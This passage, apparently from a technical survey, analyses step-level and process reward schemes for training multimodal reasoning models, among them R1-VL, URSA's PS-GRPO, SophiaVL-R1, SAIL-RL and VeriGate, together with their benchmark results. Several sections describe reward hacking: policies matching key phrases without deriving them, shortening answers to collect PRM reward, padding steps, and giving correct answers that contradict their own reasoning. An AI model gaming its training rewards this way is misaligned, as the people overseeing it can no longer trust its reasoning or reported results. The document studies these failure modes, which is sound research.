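If instead one attempt is correct but matches no key steps, and three wrong attempts match 6, 3 and 0, the advantages are about +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70 for the wrong ones. In this case, the final answer determines which attempts are penalized, and the key steps only change the size of the penalties.

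### Results on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks for visual mathematics (MathVista, Math-Vision, MathVerse and DynaMath), one for charts (ChartQA), one for hallucination and visual illusion (HallusionBench) and two for broader image understanding (MMStar and MME). The scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are percentages, except for the MME score, which is a points total.

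| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | With outcome-only GRPO, no warm-up | R1-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 58.2 | 55.1 | 63.5 |
| Math-Vision | 16.3 | 19.1 | 24.7 |
| MathVerse | 32.5 | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| DynaMath | 42.1 | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| ChartQA | 83.0 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| HallusionBench | 50.6 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| MMStar | 60.7 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| MME | 2,327 | 2,335 | 2,376 |
| Average | 53.3 | 51.4 | 57.1 |

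R1-VL-7B scored higher than its starting model on every benchmark except MMStar. The smaller model's average rose from 41.2 to 45.8, compared with 41.4 under outcome-only GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of outcome-only GRPO to sparse rewards. Sparse rewards alone could explain a lack of progress, but not the fall from 58.2% to 55.1% on MathVista, because a group with no successful attempts produces zero advantages and should leave the policy roughly unchanged. The score may have fallen because GRPO reinforced lucky guesses among the few rewarded attempts.

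This comparison also can't isolate the step rewards, because only R1-VL had the warm-up. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test on MathVista alone, where every reinforcement learning run began from the warmed-up model:

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | MathVista |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Warm-up only | 61.2 or 61.7 |
| Warm-up, then outcome reward | 62.3 |
| Warm-up, then accuracy reward | 62.4 |
| Warm-up, then validity reward | 61.9 |
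| Warm-up, then both step rewards | 63.5 |

The paper gives two different figures for the warm-up alone. When both models get the warm-up, StepGRPO's advantage over an outcome reward shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.2, or 12 of the test's 1,000 questions. If there were 150 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a difference of 12 would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

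The results for the separate rewards give even less support to key-step matching. The accuracy reward combines the outcome reward with key-step matching, and adding the matching raised the score from 62.3% to 62.4%, or by one question. The score rose another 1.1 points only when Zhang and colleagues added the layout reward. Key steps may help in combination with the layout reward, but the differences are too small to tell. Varying the number of attempts per question between two and six moved the score over a similar range, from 62.5% to 63.7%, with a dip at five.

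Most of the improvement probably comes from imitating good solutions. The same results include scores on six of the eight benchmarks for Mulberry-7B, an earlier model trained only to imitate the Mulberry solutions. R1-VL-7B beats it on three by at most 0.6 points, ties on ChartQA and loses on MMStar and MME. Zhang and colleagues did find that StepGRPO outperformed further imitation on MathVista when both started from the warmed-up model and trained for the same number of steps. That supports using reinforcement learning after the warm-up, though an outcome reward might have done nearly as well.

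### What the rules cannot see

The definitions of the two rewards imply several blind spots, which Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not test.

The accuracy reward checks whether a phrase appears in the response, not whether the response derived it. The extraction prompt covers objects named in the image description, so for the bar chart question it would probably produce "umbrellas" and "hats" among the key steps. Both words appear in the question, so a response can match them without using the image. A response can also match "right triangle" while denying that the triangle is one, or match a number by listing several candidates. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites R1-VL among the dense rewards from handcrafted rules or auxiliary models that it describes as prone to reward hacking.

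A correct solution can also be penalised for using a different method from the reference. Suppose all four attempts are correct and well laid out, but three follow the reference and match 5 of 6 key steps, while the fourth uses a different method and matches only 1. The first three each get a reward of about 2.08, and the fourth gets about 2.02. After normalisation the fourth has an advantage of −1.73, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution. An outcome reward would have given all four an advantage of zero.

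A geometry problem in the supplement shows how an error can pass both checks. Line AB touches a circle with centre O at point A, and the question asks for the diameter, given AB = 8 and OB = 10. R1-VL's description of the image wrongly calls OB a radius. Its later steps treat OB as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, calculate the radius as 6 and reach the correct answer, 12. The false statement is never corrected, but the response has the right answer and all its parts in order, and Zhang and colleagues present it as an example of logically consistent reasoning. The rewards would not have penalised this error, though one response is not enough evidence that they caused it.

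### Replacing phrases with written criteria

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that R1-VL's key steps are too short to show whether a conclusion is justified. It replaces the key steps with criteria written as full statements, averaging about 23 words. For each question, a partly trained policy writes eight solutions. If more than three reach the right answer, a text-only language model compares them and turns the steps they share into about three or four criteria. This produced criteria for 67% of the training questions.

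During training, another language model judges which criteria each response meets, and the fraction met becomes part of the reward. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the judge recognises the required relations even though the response uses different symbols, which a text match would miss. A valid but unusual method could still score lower, because the criteria come from steps that several solutions share. The judge does not see the image, so it can check a response's claims about the image only against the criteria. Like StepGRPO, AutoRubric gives each rollout a single reward, so it does not credit individual steps.

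Jia and colleagues also measured how often a model's reasoning supports its final answer. Their strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it agrees with the conclusion of the reasoning before it. These are averages over five benchmarks for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Reward during training | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75 | 47.06 |
| Outcome and judge without criteria | 53.11 | 49.43 |
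| Outcome and judge with criteria | 55.26 | 53.24 |

Compared with the outcome reward, the criteria raised standard accuracy by 1.5 points and strict accuracy by 6.2 points. Under the outcome reward, about 12% of the correct answers contradicted the model's own reasoning, compared with about 4% under AutoRubric. Benchmarks that check only final answers, like those used to test R1-VL, would miss most of this improvement. The judge made each training step take about 40% longer.

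In the same evaluation, R1-VL-7B averaged 40.89% standard accuracy and 38.44% strict accuracy, so about 6% of its correct answers contradicted its reasoning. Strict accuracy would not catch cases where the model mentions a key phrase without deriving it, as long as the conclusion of its reasoning matches its answer. Jia and colleagues did not train their own starting model with key-step matching, so their results don't show how much of AutoRubric's advantage comes from better criteria.

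In their retest, R1-VL-7B also scores 54.9% on MathVista, 8.6 points below the original figure. Jia and colleagues attribute such differences between papers mainly to the judge models and evaluation software. The difference is larger than the 5.3-point gain over Qwen2-VL-7B reported in the original paper. They did not retest Qwen2-VL-7B, so the size of the gain under their protocol is unknown.

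## URSA and the failure of plain step scores in training

The fixed rules of R1-VL can't determine whether a step is true, but a trained PRM can estimate it. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for visual mathematics and used its scores in the reward. Two simple ways of using the scores left the policy less accurate than training on final answers alone. A more cautious rule, which uses the PRM only to flag correct answers as doubtful, did better.

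The URSA project's policy, URSA-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was first trained on about a million worked solutions that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote or rewrote. The PRM starts from URSA-8B.

### Searching for the first error

The PRM's training set, DualMath-1.1M, has two parts. For the larger one, Luo and colleagues collected about 553,000 solutions in which URSA-8B had reached a wrong answer, and looked for the first wrong step in each. They used Monte Carlo labels, as VisualPRM does, but ran a binary search instead of checking every step. They had the model continue from the middle step 16 times. If any continuation reached the right answer, they assumed that the error came later and searched the second half; otherwise, they searched the first half. They repeated this until they had located the step. A 12-step solution needs at most four rounds instead of 12.

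Every step before the error then gets a positive label, and the error and all later steps get negative labels. Luo and colleagues added about 180,000 correct solutions with every step labeled positive. They report a total of 773,000, although the two figures add up to 733,000.

A lucky continuation can mislabel more steps here than in VisualPRM's data, where it mislabels only one. Suppose the model misreads a bar in step 2 of 12, but one continuation from step 6 still reaches the right answer. The search then moves on to steps 7 to 12, and the first six steps all get positive labels, including the misreading.

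The other part has about 302,000 solutions with a deliberate misreading of the image. Gemini takes a correct solution, changes one detail that came from the image, and continues the solution with the changed detail. In one example, the task is to find the coefficients of a cubic function from points on its graph. Gemini changes the point (−3, −8) to (−3, −7), and the later steps solve the new equations correctly, arriving at a = 5/6 instead of a = 1. All of these steps get negative labels because they use the wrong point, even though the algebra is correct.

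### Choosing among 32 answers

The PRM worked well as a judge of finished answers. It picked the response with the highest average step score. Luo and colleagues compared it with majority voting and with an ordinary InternVL2.5-8B used as an outcome scorer. We-Math and GeoQA, which were not in the earlier comparisons, test school mathematics and geometry. The figures are percentage accuracies with URSA-8B as the policy.

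| Selection from 32 answers | MathVerse | MathVista (geometry) | Math-Vision | We-Math | DynaMath | GeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 50.7 | 85.4 | 33.1 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 75.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.3 | 85.1 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 47.7 | 75.6 |
| URSA's PRM | 55.0 | 87.2 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 50.5 | 78.1 |

The lead over majority voting ranges from 1.7 to 4.3 points. It is similar, at 2.0 to 3.0 points, when the answers come from a different model, AtomThink-EMOVA.

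Training on the inserted misreadings improves the PRM. When Luo and colleagues left them out, its score on the geometry part of MathVista dropped from 87.2% to 83.2%, which is worse than majority voting. Similarly, Ong and colleagues' PRM was trained without perception errors and approved every false image description.

### Two plain rewards

For reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues began with 20,000 questions and had URSA-8B attempt each one eight times. They dropped the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, which left about 15,000. They then compared GRPO with an outcome reward against two versions of GRPO that also used the PRM.

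The averaged version adds the mean step score to the outcome reward. A correct answer with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets a total reward of 1.8, and a wrong answer with the same scores gets 0.8.

The per-step version gives different steps different advantages. For step t of a rollout, the advantage is

Aₜ = sₜ × P + O

where sₜ is the PRM's score for the step, P is the rollout's average step score after normalisation within the group, and O is its outcome reward after the same normalisation.

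This formula gives the best steps the most credit in a rollout with an above-average score, but in a below-average one it penalises them the most. Suppose a failed answer to the bar chart question has step scores of 0.9 for the umbrella reading, 0.2 for the misread hat bar and 0.1 for the subtraction, and that its average of 0.4 lies one standard deviation below the group's mean. Then P is −1, and the PRM's part of the advantage is −0.9, −0.2 and −0.1, so the correct reading gets a larger penalty than the misreading. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by normalising each step score separately. The poor result of the per-step version is therefore weak evidence against step-level credit in general.

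Luo and colleagues tracked accuracy on 500 random questions from URSA-8B's own collection of worked solutions. Both versions with the PRM ended with lower accuracy than outcome-only GRPO. The responses also became shorter and had fewer steps as training went on.

The paper includes examples of the shorter responses. In one, the question gives three neighbouring angles in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, with rays that bisect the first and last. The angle between the two rays is 84°, and the task is to find the first of the three angles. The response's first three steps correctly restate the ratio, the bisectors and the 84°, so they are hard to fault. The fourth and last step, the only one that calculates anything, treats 84° as all nine parts of the ratio and gets 18.66°. This is wrong because the bisectors enclose only half of each outer angle, so 84° covers six parts and the answer is 28°.

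In another example, on an opinion poll chart, the response correctly reads a line as starting at 50% but uses 67 for the same value two steps later. In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues call the pattern "perception, describe and short reasoning". A policy that has learned it earns process reward for the safe steps of perception and description and leaves out most of the riskier reasoning.

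### Why the PRM favours stopping early

Luo and colleagues attribute the shortening to the PRM's training labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, every step after the first error is labelled negative, so negative labels are concentrated towards the end. The PRM therefore learns to give late steps low scores, and the policy learns to finish sooner.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that every training solution has eight steps, that three quarters of the solutions are wrong (about the proportion in the larger part of DualMath-1.1M), and that the first error is equally likely at each step. Then 91% of first steps have a positive label, but only 25% of eighth steps do. A PRM that had learned to score steps only by their position would give an average of 0.81 to a three-step response and 0.58 to an eight-step one.

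This is the opposite of the padding problem, because an extra step at the end starts at a disadvantage however easy it is.

The outcome reward doesn't prevent this. In the averaged version, it does keep a wrong answer from earning more than a right one, because average step scores lie between 0 and 1. But when every attempt in a group fails, or every one succeeds, only the PRM's scores distinguish the attempts. If seven failed attempts use eight steps and average 0.58, and one stops after three steps with an average of 0.81, the short attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Dropping questions whose sampled attempts all succeed or all fail before training makes such groups rarer, but they still occur by chance and as the policy changes.

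Random noise in the PRM could explain part of the lost accuracy, but not a steady drift towards shorter answers. The labels are a plausible cause of the drift, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect because it didn't compare this PRM with one whose labels are less biased against late steps.

Work on text models suggests that the training algorithm can also produce similar behaviour. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking with PRMs mainly to the usual practice of crediting a step with the sum of all the rewards that follow it, which teaches a policy to produce whatever steps score highly. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. *Logs of PURE*, a published set of training records, describes a run with a step-level baseline that favoured answers with fewer steps. The policy learned to write each answer as one enormous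 step, which removed the divisions between steps but not the text. A falling step count therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is reasoning less. In URSA's experiment, the responses also became shorter.

### Looking only for sudden drops

To find out which of the PRM's signals they could still trust, Luo and colleagues checked how well it picked the best of several rollouts during GRPO training, and how often a sharp fall in its scores coincided with a wrong answer. Both measures stayed fairly steady. The researchers concluded that absolute scores are unreliable as training targets, but that comparisons between scores are more reliable.

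Their repair, PS-GRPO (short for Process-Supervised GRPO), ignores the level. For each rollout with step scores p₁, p₂ and so on, it finds the largest relative fall between one step and the next:

δ = max (pⱼ − pⱼ₊₁) / pⱼ

If δ reaches a threshold ρ, the rollout has what Luo and colleagues call a drop-moment. The reward R is then

- 1 for a correct answer without a drop-moment,
- 1 − γ for a correct answer with one,
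- 0 for a wrong answer.

URSA sets ρ, the threshold for a relative drop in step score, to 0.3 and the penalty γ to 0.5. In the paper's example, the task is to find an angle in rhombus ABCD, given a 28° angle between a side and a diagonal. The response reaches the right answer, 62°, in four steps that score 0.95, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.73. The drop from 0.95 to 0.64 is (0.95 − 0.64) / 0.95, or 33%. This exceeds the threshold, so the response earns 0.5 instead of 1.

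The PRM correctly flagged the second step, which states that angle ODC is 90°. That angle is 62°; the right angle is DOC. The mistake doesn't affect the answer, because the later steps use a different angle. An outcome reward would have given full credit to this response and to another in the paper, which reaches the correct answer, 6 cm, by guessing ("Let me guess") that the perimeter of a small triangle equals one side of a larger one.

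The rule compares neighbouring steps, so it does not penalise a gradual decline. Scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.52, 0.39 and 0.29 fall by about a quarter each time and never trigger the penalty, although the last is less than a third of the first. This removes the main reason for stopping early, since the PRM's scores fall gradually over a whole solution. The threshold also filters out small, noisy changes in score.

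The rule also has gaps. A response whose step scores start at 0.3 and stay there avoids the penalty. The rule is also still biased against long answers, though less strongly, because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each move from one step to the next has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a response with four steps has a 14% chance of triggering the penalty, and one with 11 steps has a 40% chance.

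The checks on the PRM's reliability are also limited if the policy was training on outcome rewards at the time, because nothing was pushing it towards the PRM's mistakes. The PRM's scores can look stable under those conditions and still become less reliable once a policy trains on them.

### How the penalty enters the update

GRPO's normalisation means that the effect of a 0.5 depends on the other rollouts in the group. These are the advantages for some groups of eight, with γ at 0.5:

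| Group | Correct, no drop | Correct, with drop | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 1 correct with a drop, 4 wrong | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| 5 correct, 1 correct with a drop, 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 7 correct, 1 correct with a drop | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |
| 4 correct with a drop, 4 wrong | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 wrong | – | – | 0 |

PS-GRPO still slightly reinforces a correct answer with a doubtful step on a hard question, but makes such an answer less likely on an easier one. The penalty is strongest when every answer is correct, where outcome-only GRPO provides no training signal. False alarms also do the most harm in this case, and lowering γ doesn't help because GRPO rescales any gap in reward to the same advantage of −2.65.

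If every correct answer in a group has a drop-moment, the result is the same as under outcome-only GRPO, because rewards of 0.5 and 0 normalise to the same values as rewards of 1 and 0. A PRM that flags too many drop-moments therefore does limited harm, as long as γ stays below 1.

### What PS-GRPO gained

Both PS-GRPO and outcome-only GRPO trained on the same 15,000 questions with eight rollouts each. Luo and colleagues report an average relative improvement over URSA-8B of 6.8% for PS-GRPO and 3.1% for outcome-only GRPO. The scores behind the PS-GRPO figure are, in per cent:

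| Benchmark | URSA-8B | After PS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 45.7 | 50.9 |
| Math-Vision | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| MathVista (geometry) | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| We-Math | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| DynaMath | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| GeoQA | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Average | 54.7 | 58.2 |

Going from 54.7 to 58.2 is a relative gain of 6.4%, slightly less than the paper's 6.8%. A gain of 3.1% would put outcome-only GRPO at about 56.4, so the PRM added roughly 1.8 points. Even that may be too high, because the paper reports a MathVerse score of 50.9 for the trained model, but its scores on the benchmark's six parts average 47.9. For URSA-8B, the six parts average 45.7, which matches the reported score. With 47.9 in place of 50.9, the trained model's overall average would be 57.7.

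Luo and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty and the threshold:

| Penalty γ | Threshold ρ | Average of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 56.3 |

With the full penalty, a correct answer with a drop-moment receives as little reward as a wrong one, and the average falls to 56.3, about the same as outcome-only GRPO. The effects of the PRM's correct and mistaken penalties seem to cancel out at that setting. Luo and colleagues warn that such a high penalty relies too heavily on the PRM and can leave a group with no reward at all.

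The headline result, 58.2, is the best of the six settings measured on the same benchmarks. The other four partial penalties scored between 57.0 and 57.9, which is 0.6 to 1.5 points above the implied score for outcome-only GRPO. These consistent gains are better evidence for the method than the top score, though differences of this size could shrink if the experiment were repeated.

On We-Math, which sorts problems by the number of steps they require, the accuracy gain after PS-GRPO grew with the number of steps. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.6% on one-step problems, from 56.4% to 64.2% on two-step problems, and from 41.8% to 52.7% on three-step problems. The paper does not report this breakdown for outcome-only GRPO, which might have produced the same pattern.

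The PRM also helped policies other than the one whose errors it was trained on. InternVL2.5-8B rose from 45.2 to 51.7 after training on URSA's worked solutions, and to 54.7 after PS-GRPO. MultiMath rose from 43.1 to 48.7 and then to 51.2 after the same two stages. Again, there is no run with an outcome reward alone, so each model's gain from PS-GRPO combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the PRM.

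### The cost of giving wrong answers nothing

In PS-GRPO, the PRM can lower the reward but never raise it. Even a very inaccurate PRM can only cut the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0 however high its steps score. The response about the three angles, which gives 18.66°, therefore gains no reward from its tidy opening.

But PS-GRPO gives up one of the main reasons for using a PRM because, like outcome-only GRPO, it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. URSA's experiment hardly tests this limitation, because Luo and colleagues had removed the questions that URSA-8B failed eight times out of eight. The remaining questions were school-level mathematics that the policy could sometimes solve, where outcome rewards already work fairly well.

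Like StepGRPO, PS-GRPO gives up credit for individual steps, because its penalty applies to the whole response. *PRPO* (2026) raises the same objection to other methods that adjust outcome rewards with a PRM, arguing that they still give each response a single reward and so waste much of the step-level information. Other methods, including SophiaVL-R1, tie reasoning scores to the answer in different ways, and they vary in how much they use the scores and how far they trust them.

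### Drop-moments in satellite images

In *GeoSolver*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended the drop rule from mathematics to satellite-image tasks such as locating a described object or counting aircraft. They too built a PRM from Monte Carlo labels and deliberate errors. About 1.4 million of its training samples came from the policy's own attempts, and about 0.7 million came from correct reasoning that they had altered by shifting a bounding box or changing a fact such as a count.

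They also warn of length bias, but explain it differently. Longer chains of reasoning have more chances to go wrong, so a PRM learns to associate length with error. By this explanation, the bias would affect PRMs in general, not only those trained on URSA's labels.

GeoSolver's rule measures the absolute fall in the score, while URSA's measures the relative fall. A fall from 0.40 to 0.25 is a relative drop of 38%, enough to meet URSA's threshold, but an absolute drop of only 0.15. GeoSolver's rule is therefore more lenient when scores are already low.

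A larger difference is that the outcome score can take any value from 0 to 1. For a bounding box, it can be the overlap with the correct box. If the reasoning contains a drop-moment, the rule multiplies this score by a factor below 1. A poor box with an overlap of 0.2 still gets a higher reward than one with 0.1, so weak attempts remain distinguishable. This depends on the graded outcome score, not the PRM, so it would not carry over to a mathematics problem with a single right answer.

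GeoSolver also restores some credit for individual steps. The policy doesn't write separate rollouts from the beginning. It branches at points where it is uncertain about the next token, which produces a tree of attempts with shared openings. The value V of a step is the average reward of all the attempts that pass through it. Its advantage is

A = [(V − V_root) + (V − V_parent)] / √n

where V_root is the average over the whole tree, V_parent is the value of the step before, and n is the number of attempts that share the step.

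Suppose a tree splits once into two branches with two attempts each. The attempts on the first branch score 0.8 and 0.6, so the branch has a value of 0.7. Those on the second have outcome scores of 0.8 and 0.2, but the better one contains a drop-moment, so a factor of 0.5 reduces its score to 0.4. The second branch therefore has a value of 0.3, and the average for the tree is 0.5. The steps at the split get advantages of about +0.28 and −0.28. Without the penalty, the second branch would have a value of 0.5, and the gap between the branches would be half as large. A drop in the PRM's scores during one attempt thus lowers the advantage of the earlier step that led to it, while the opening shared by all four attempts gets an advantage of zero.

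In Sun and colleagues' comparison, GeoSolver scored 75.6% on DIOR-RSVG, which tests how well a model locates objects from a description. The score is the average overlap with the correct box. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a general reasoning model from the same family as GeoSolver's starting model, scored 39.4%. Most of that gap can't be credited to the drop rule, because GeoSolver was also trained on 380,000 worked examples about satellite images before reinforcement learning began.

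## SophiaVL-R1 and other limits on trust in a reasoning score

URSA's drop rule lets a PRM lower the reward for a correct answer but never raise any reward. *SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict reward that adds a learned score for the reasoning to the score for the answer. The learned score gets less weight on questions where it looks unreliable, and its weight also falls as training goes on.

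### One score for the whole solution

SophiaVL-R1's scorer gives a complete solution one score between 0 and 1, so it doesn't credit individual steps. Fan and colleagues decided against step scores because a fixed division into steps can be too rigid, especially for general questions, and because a policy can exploit step scores by repeating valid steps or inserting empty ones.

To train a 3-billion-parameter scorer, Fan and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and collected 470,331 of its responses during training, so the data included the kinds of mistakes that reinforcement learning produces. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, graded the reasoning in each response for logic, correct methods, errors, consistent use of one language and redundancy, ignoring whether the final answer was right. Fan and colleagues then filtered out noisy examples and evened out the distribution of grades, which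 left 156,703 examples.

One of the paper's examples asks for y in a parallelogram and offers four options. A response sets up the wrong equation, gets 22.33, and picks the correct option, 6, although 22.33 isn't close to any option. The scorer gives this response 0.2 and gives 0.9 to one that derives 6 properly.

The scorer is far from reliable in general, though. On VLRewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, its accuracy rose from 43.1% before training to 48.6% after, still slightly below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

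### Trust-GRPO

The training algorithm, Trust-GRPO, checks the scorer against the known answers. For each question, it averages the reasoning scores of the correct rollouts (μ_c) and of the wrong ones (μ_w). The trust weight γ is then

- γ = 1 if μ_c ≥ μ_w,
- γ = e^(μ_c − μ_w) if μ_c < μ_w.

The reward for a rollout at training step t is

R = R_outcome + α × γ × e^(−t/T) × R_reasoning

where α is 0.3 and T is the total number of training steps, 1,500. The last exponential fades the reasoning score over training, as a later video-editing experiment does with a turn-level reward. It falls from 1 to 1/e, or about 0.37, so the score never disappears completely. A perfect reasoning score with full trust adds 0.3 at the start and 0.11 at the end.

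Suppose that a group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, and that the wrong ones get the higher reasoning scores, averaging 0.7 against 0.4. The weight is then e^(−0.3), or 0.74. At the start of training, the rewards and advantages are:

| Answer | Reasoning score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1.11 | +1.04 | +1.06 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 1.07 | +0.95 | +0.93 |
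| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.90 | −0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.11 | −1.09 | −1.13 |

The weight hardly changes the update. A reasoning score can add at most 0.3, so even without the weight, a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one.

The reasoning score matters more when the outcome reward is graded. Fan and colleagues score free-text answers by word overlap with a reference answer. In one of their examples, a response that covers eight key points gets a reasoning score of 0.0, and one that covers six gets 0.8. At the start of training, that difference changes the total reward by 0.24, enough to reverse a modest lead in word overlap.

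Neither safeguard works when all rollouts have the same outcome reward. If they all fail, there are no correct rollouts to average, so γ is undefined. Even if γ were set to a positive value, GRPO's normalisation would cancel it, as it cancels the fading. The policy can therefore still learn from a group of failed attempts, but what it learns depends entirely on the scorer. The same is true when every rollout succeeds, which becomes more common as the policy improves. With a success rate of 90%, all eight rollouts in a group are correct 43% of the time.

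The weight can also penalise an accurate scorer. If the correct answers to a question are mostly lucky guesses, and the wrong ones contain good reasoning with a slip at the end, an accurate scorer will score the wrong ones higher. Trust-GRPO treats this as a sign that the scorer is unreliable.

### What the safeguards added

Fan and colleagues trained several versions of the model and tested them on seven benchmarks. Six of them report percentages, including MMBench, a general test of image understanding:

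| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | ChartQA | MMBench | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 44.0 | 58.7 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning score, no weight or fading | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| Reasoning score, fading only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
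| Both safeguards, untrained scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Both safeguards (SophiaVL-R1) | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 66.7 | 70.3 |

Adding the reasoning score without safeguards removed the average gain from reinforcement learning, much as plain PRM scores hurt URSA. Fading the score raised the average by 1.7 points, and the trust weight added another 1.2. On the seventh benchmark, MME, every version with a reasoning score beat outcome-only GRPO, even the one without safeguards.

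The trust weight improved all seven results, which is some evidence that it helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It raised the MathVista score by 1.1 points, and replacing exponential fading with linear fading lowered that score by the same amount, so this benchmark may be sensitive to small changes in training. Fan and colleagues did not test the weight without fading.

The SophiaVL-R1 paper also compares its model's 48.8% on MathVerse with 30.7% for InternVL2.5-8B with VisualPRM, and suggests that its method supplies better rewards than a PRM does. But VisualPRM only selected among finished answers from a different model, so this comparison doesn't test the two methods as training rewards.

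### Multiplying the scores in SAIL-RL

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, also train multimodal models, but they multiply the scores instead of adding them. Their policy first decides whether a question needs written reasoning, then reasons if necessary, and then answers. The reward is

R = 0.9 × (judgement × reasoning × answer) + 0.1 × format

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge. The judgement score is 1 if the policy's decision about whether to reason matches Gemini's, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning score averages three yes-or-no verdicts on whether the logic is valid, whether the claims agree with the image and known facts, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

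If any factor is zero, only the 0.1 for format remains. A lucky guess that skips necessary reasoning therefore earns almost nothing, and good reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. Shu and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND, but it is less strict because the reasoning score is an average, so a correct answer that fails one of the three checks still earns 0.7.

| Reward for the 8-billion-parameter policy | Math-Vision | LogicVista |
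|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4 | 63.8 |

As in SophiaVL-R1, adding the reasoning score gave slightly worse results than leaving it out. When the reward is the average of the answer, reasoning and judgement scores, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning and judgement gets 0.67, twice as much as a correct answer that scores zero on the other two.

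Shu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than scores on a continuous scale, by 2.1 to 4.4 points on three benchmarks. They explain that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8. When the model was rewarded only for its answers, its reasoning supported the final answer less and less often late in training, but the two stayed consistent with the reasoning reward.

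Every wrong answer in the right format gets a reward of 0.1, however good its reasoning, so the policy learns nothing about its reasoning from a failed attempt. If a group contains only such answers, all its advantages are zero. Shu and colleagues avoided many of these groups by removing the specialised questions that the policy had failed on all four attempts.

The judge is also expensive, because three passes over 70,000 questions with five rollouts each produce about a million rollouts, and each may need four verdicts. Using an open judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, lowered the Math-Vision score by only one point, so the method doesn't depend on the most expensive judges.

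### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* takes the opposite approach to failed attempts. It uses the PRM only when every attempt in a group fails, and runs ordinary GRPO without the PRM when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Its experiments cover only text mathematics, where groups with no right answer are common. Its 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 46% of the questions in the MATH training set before training, and still did on 40% after one pass of GRPO.

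When every attempt in a group fails, VeriGate adds each step's PRM score to the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. It then normalises these sums over the whole group, so different steps get different advantages.

These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome only, a corrected GRPO variant (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 |
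| Product of step scores, always on | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, always on | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains, inflated by one benchmark where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. VeriGate scored 3.0 percentage points higher than GRPO and 1.2 points higher than the corrected variant. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

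The gate provides most of the protection. Adding it to the crude product reward raised the average from 10.0 to 26.7, close to the full method. The gate stops a policy from gaining PRM score at the expense of correct answers, because the PRM has no influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

However, VeriGate's formula still favours padding within a group of failed attempts. In the earlier padding example, the short attempt has three steps scored 0.9 and the long one has ten scored 0.6. If both fail, the first step of the short attempt gets an advantage of −0.15 and the first step of the long one gets +1.82. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives the opposite order.

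To test how much a model can learn from failed attempts, the paper also trains one on 2,969 MATH questions that the policy still got wrong on every attempt after one pass of GRPO. This model scored 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the same questions with GRPO. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, so some of the gap could come from GRPO making the policy worse.

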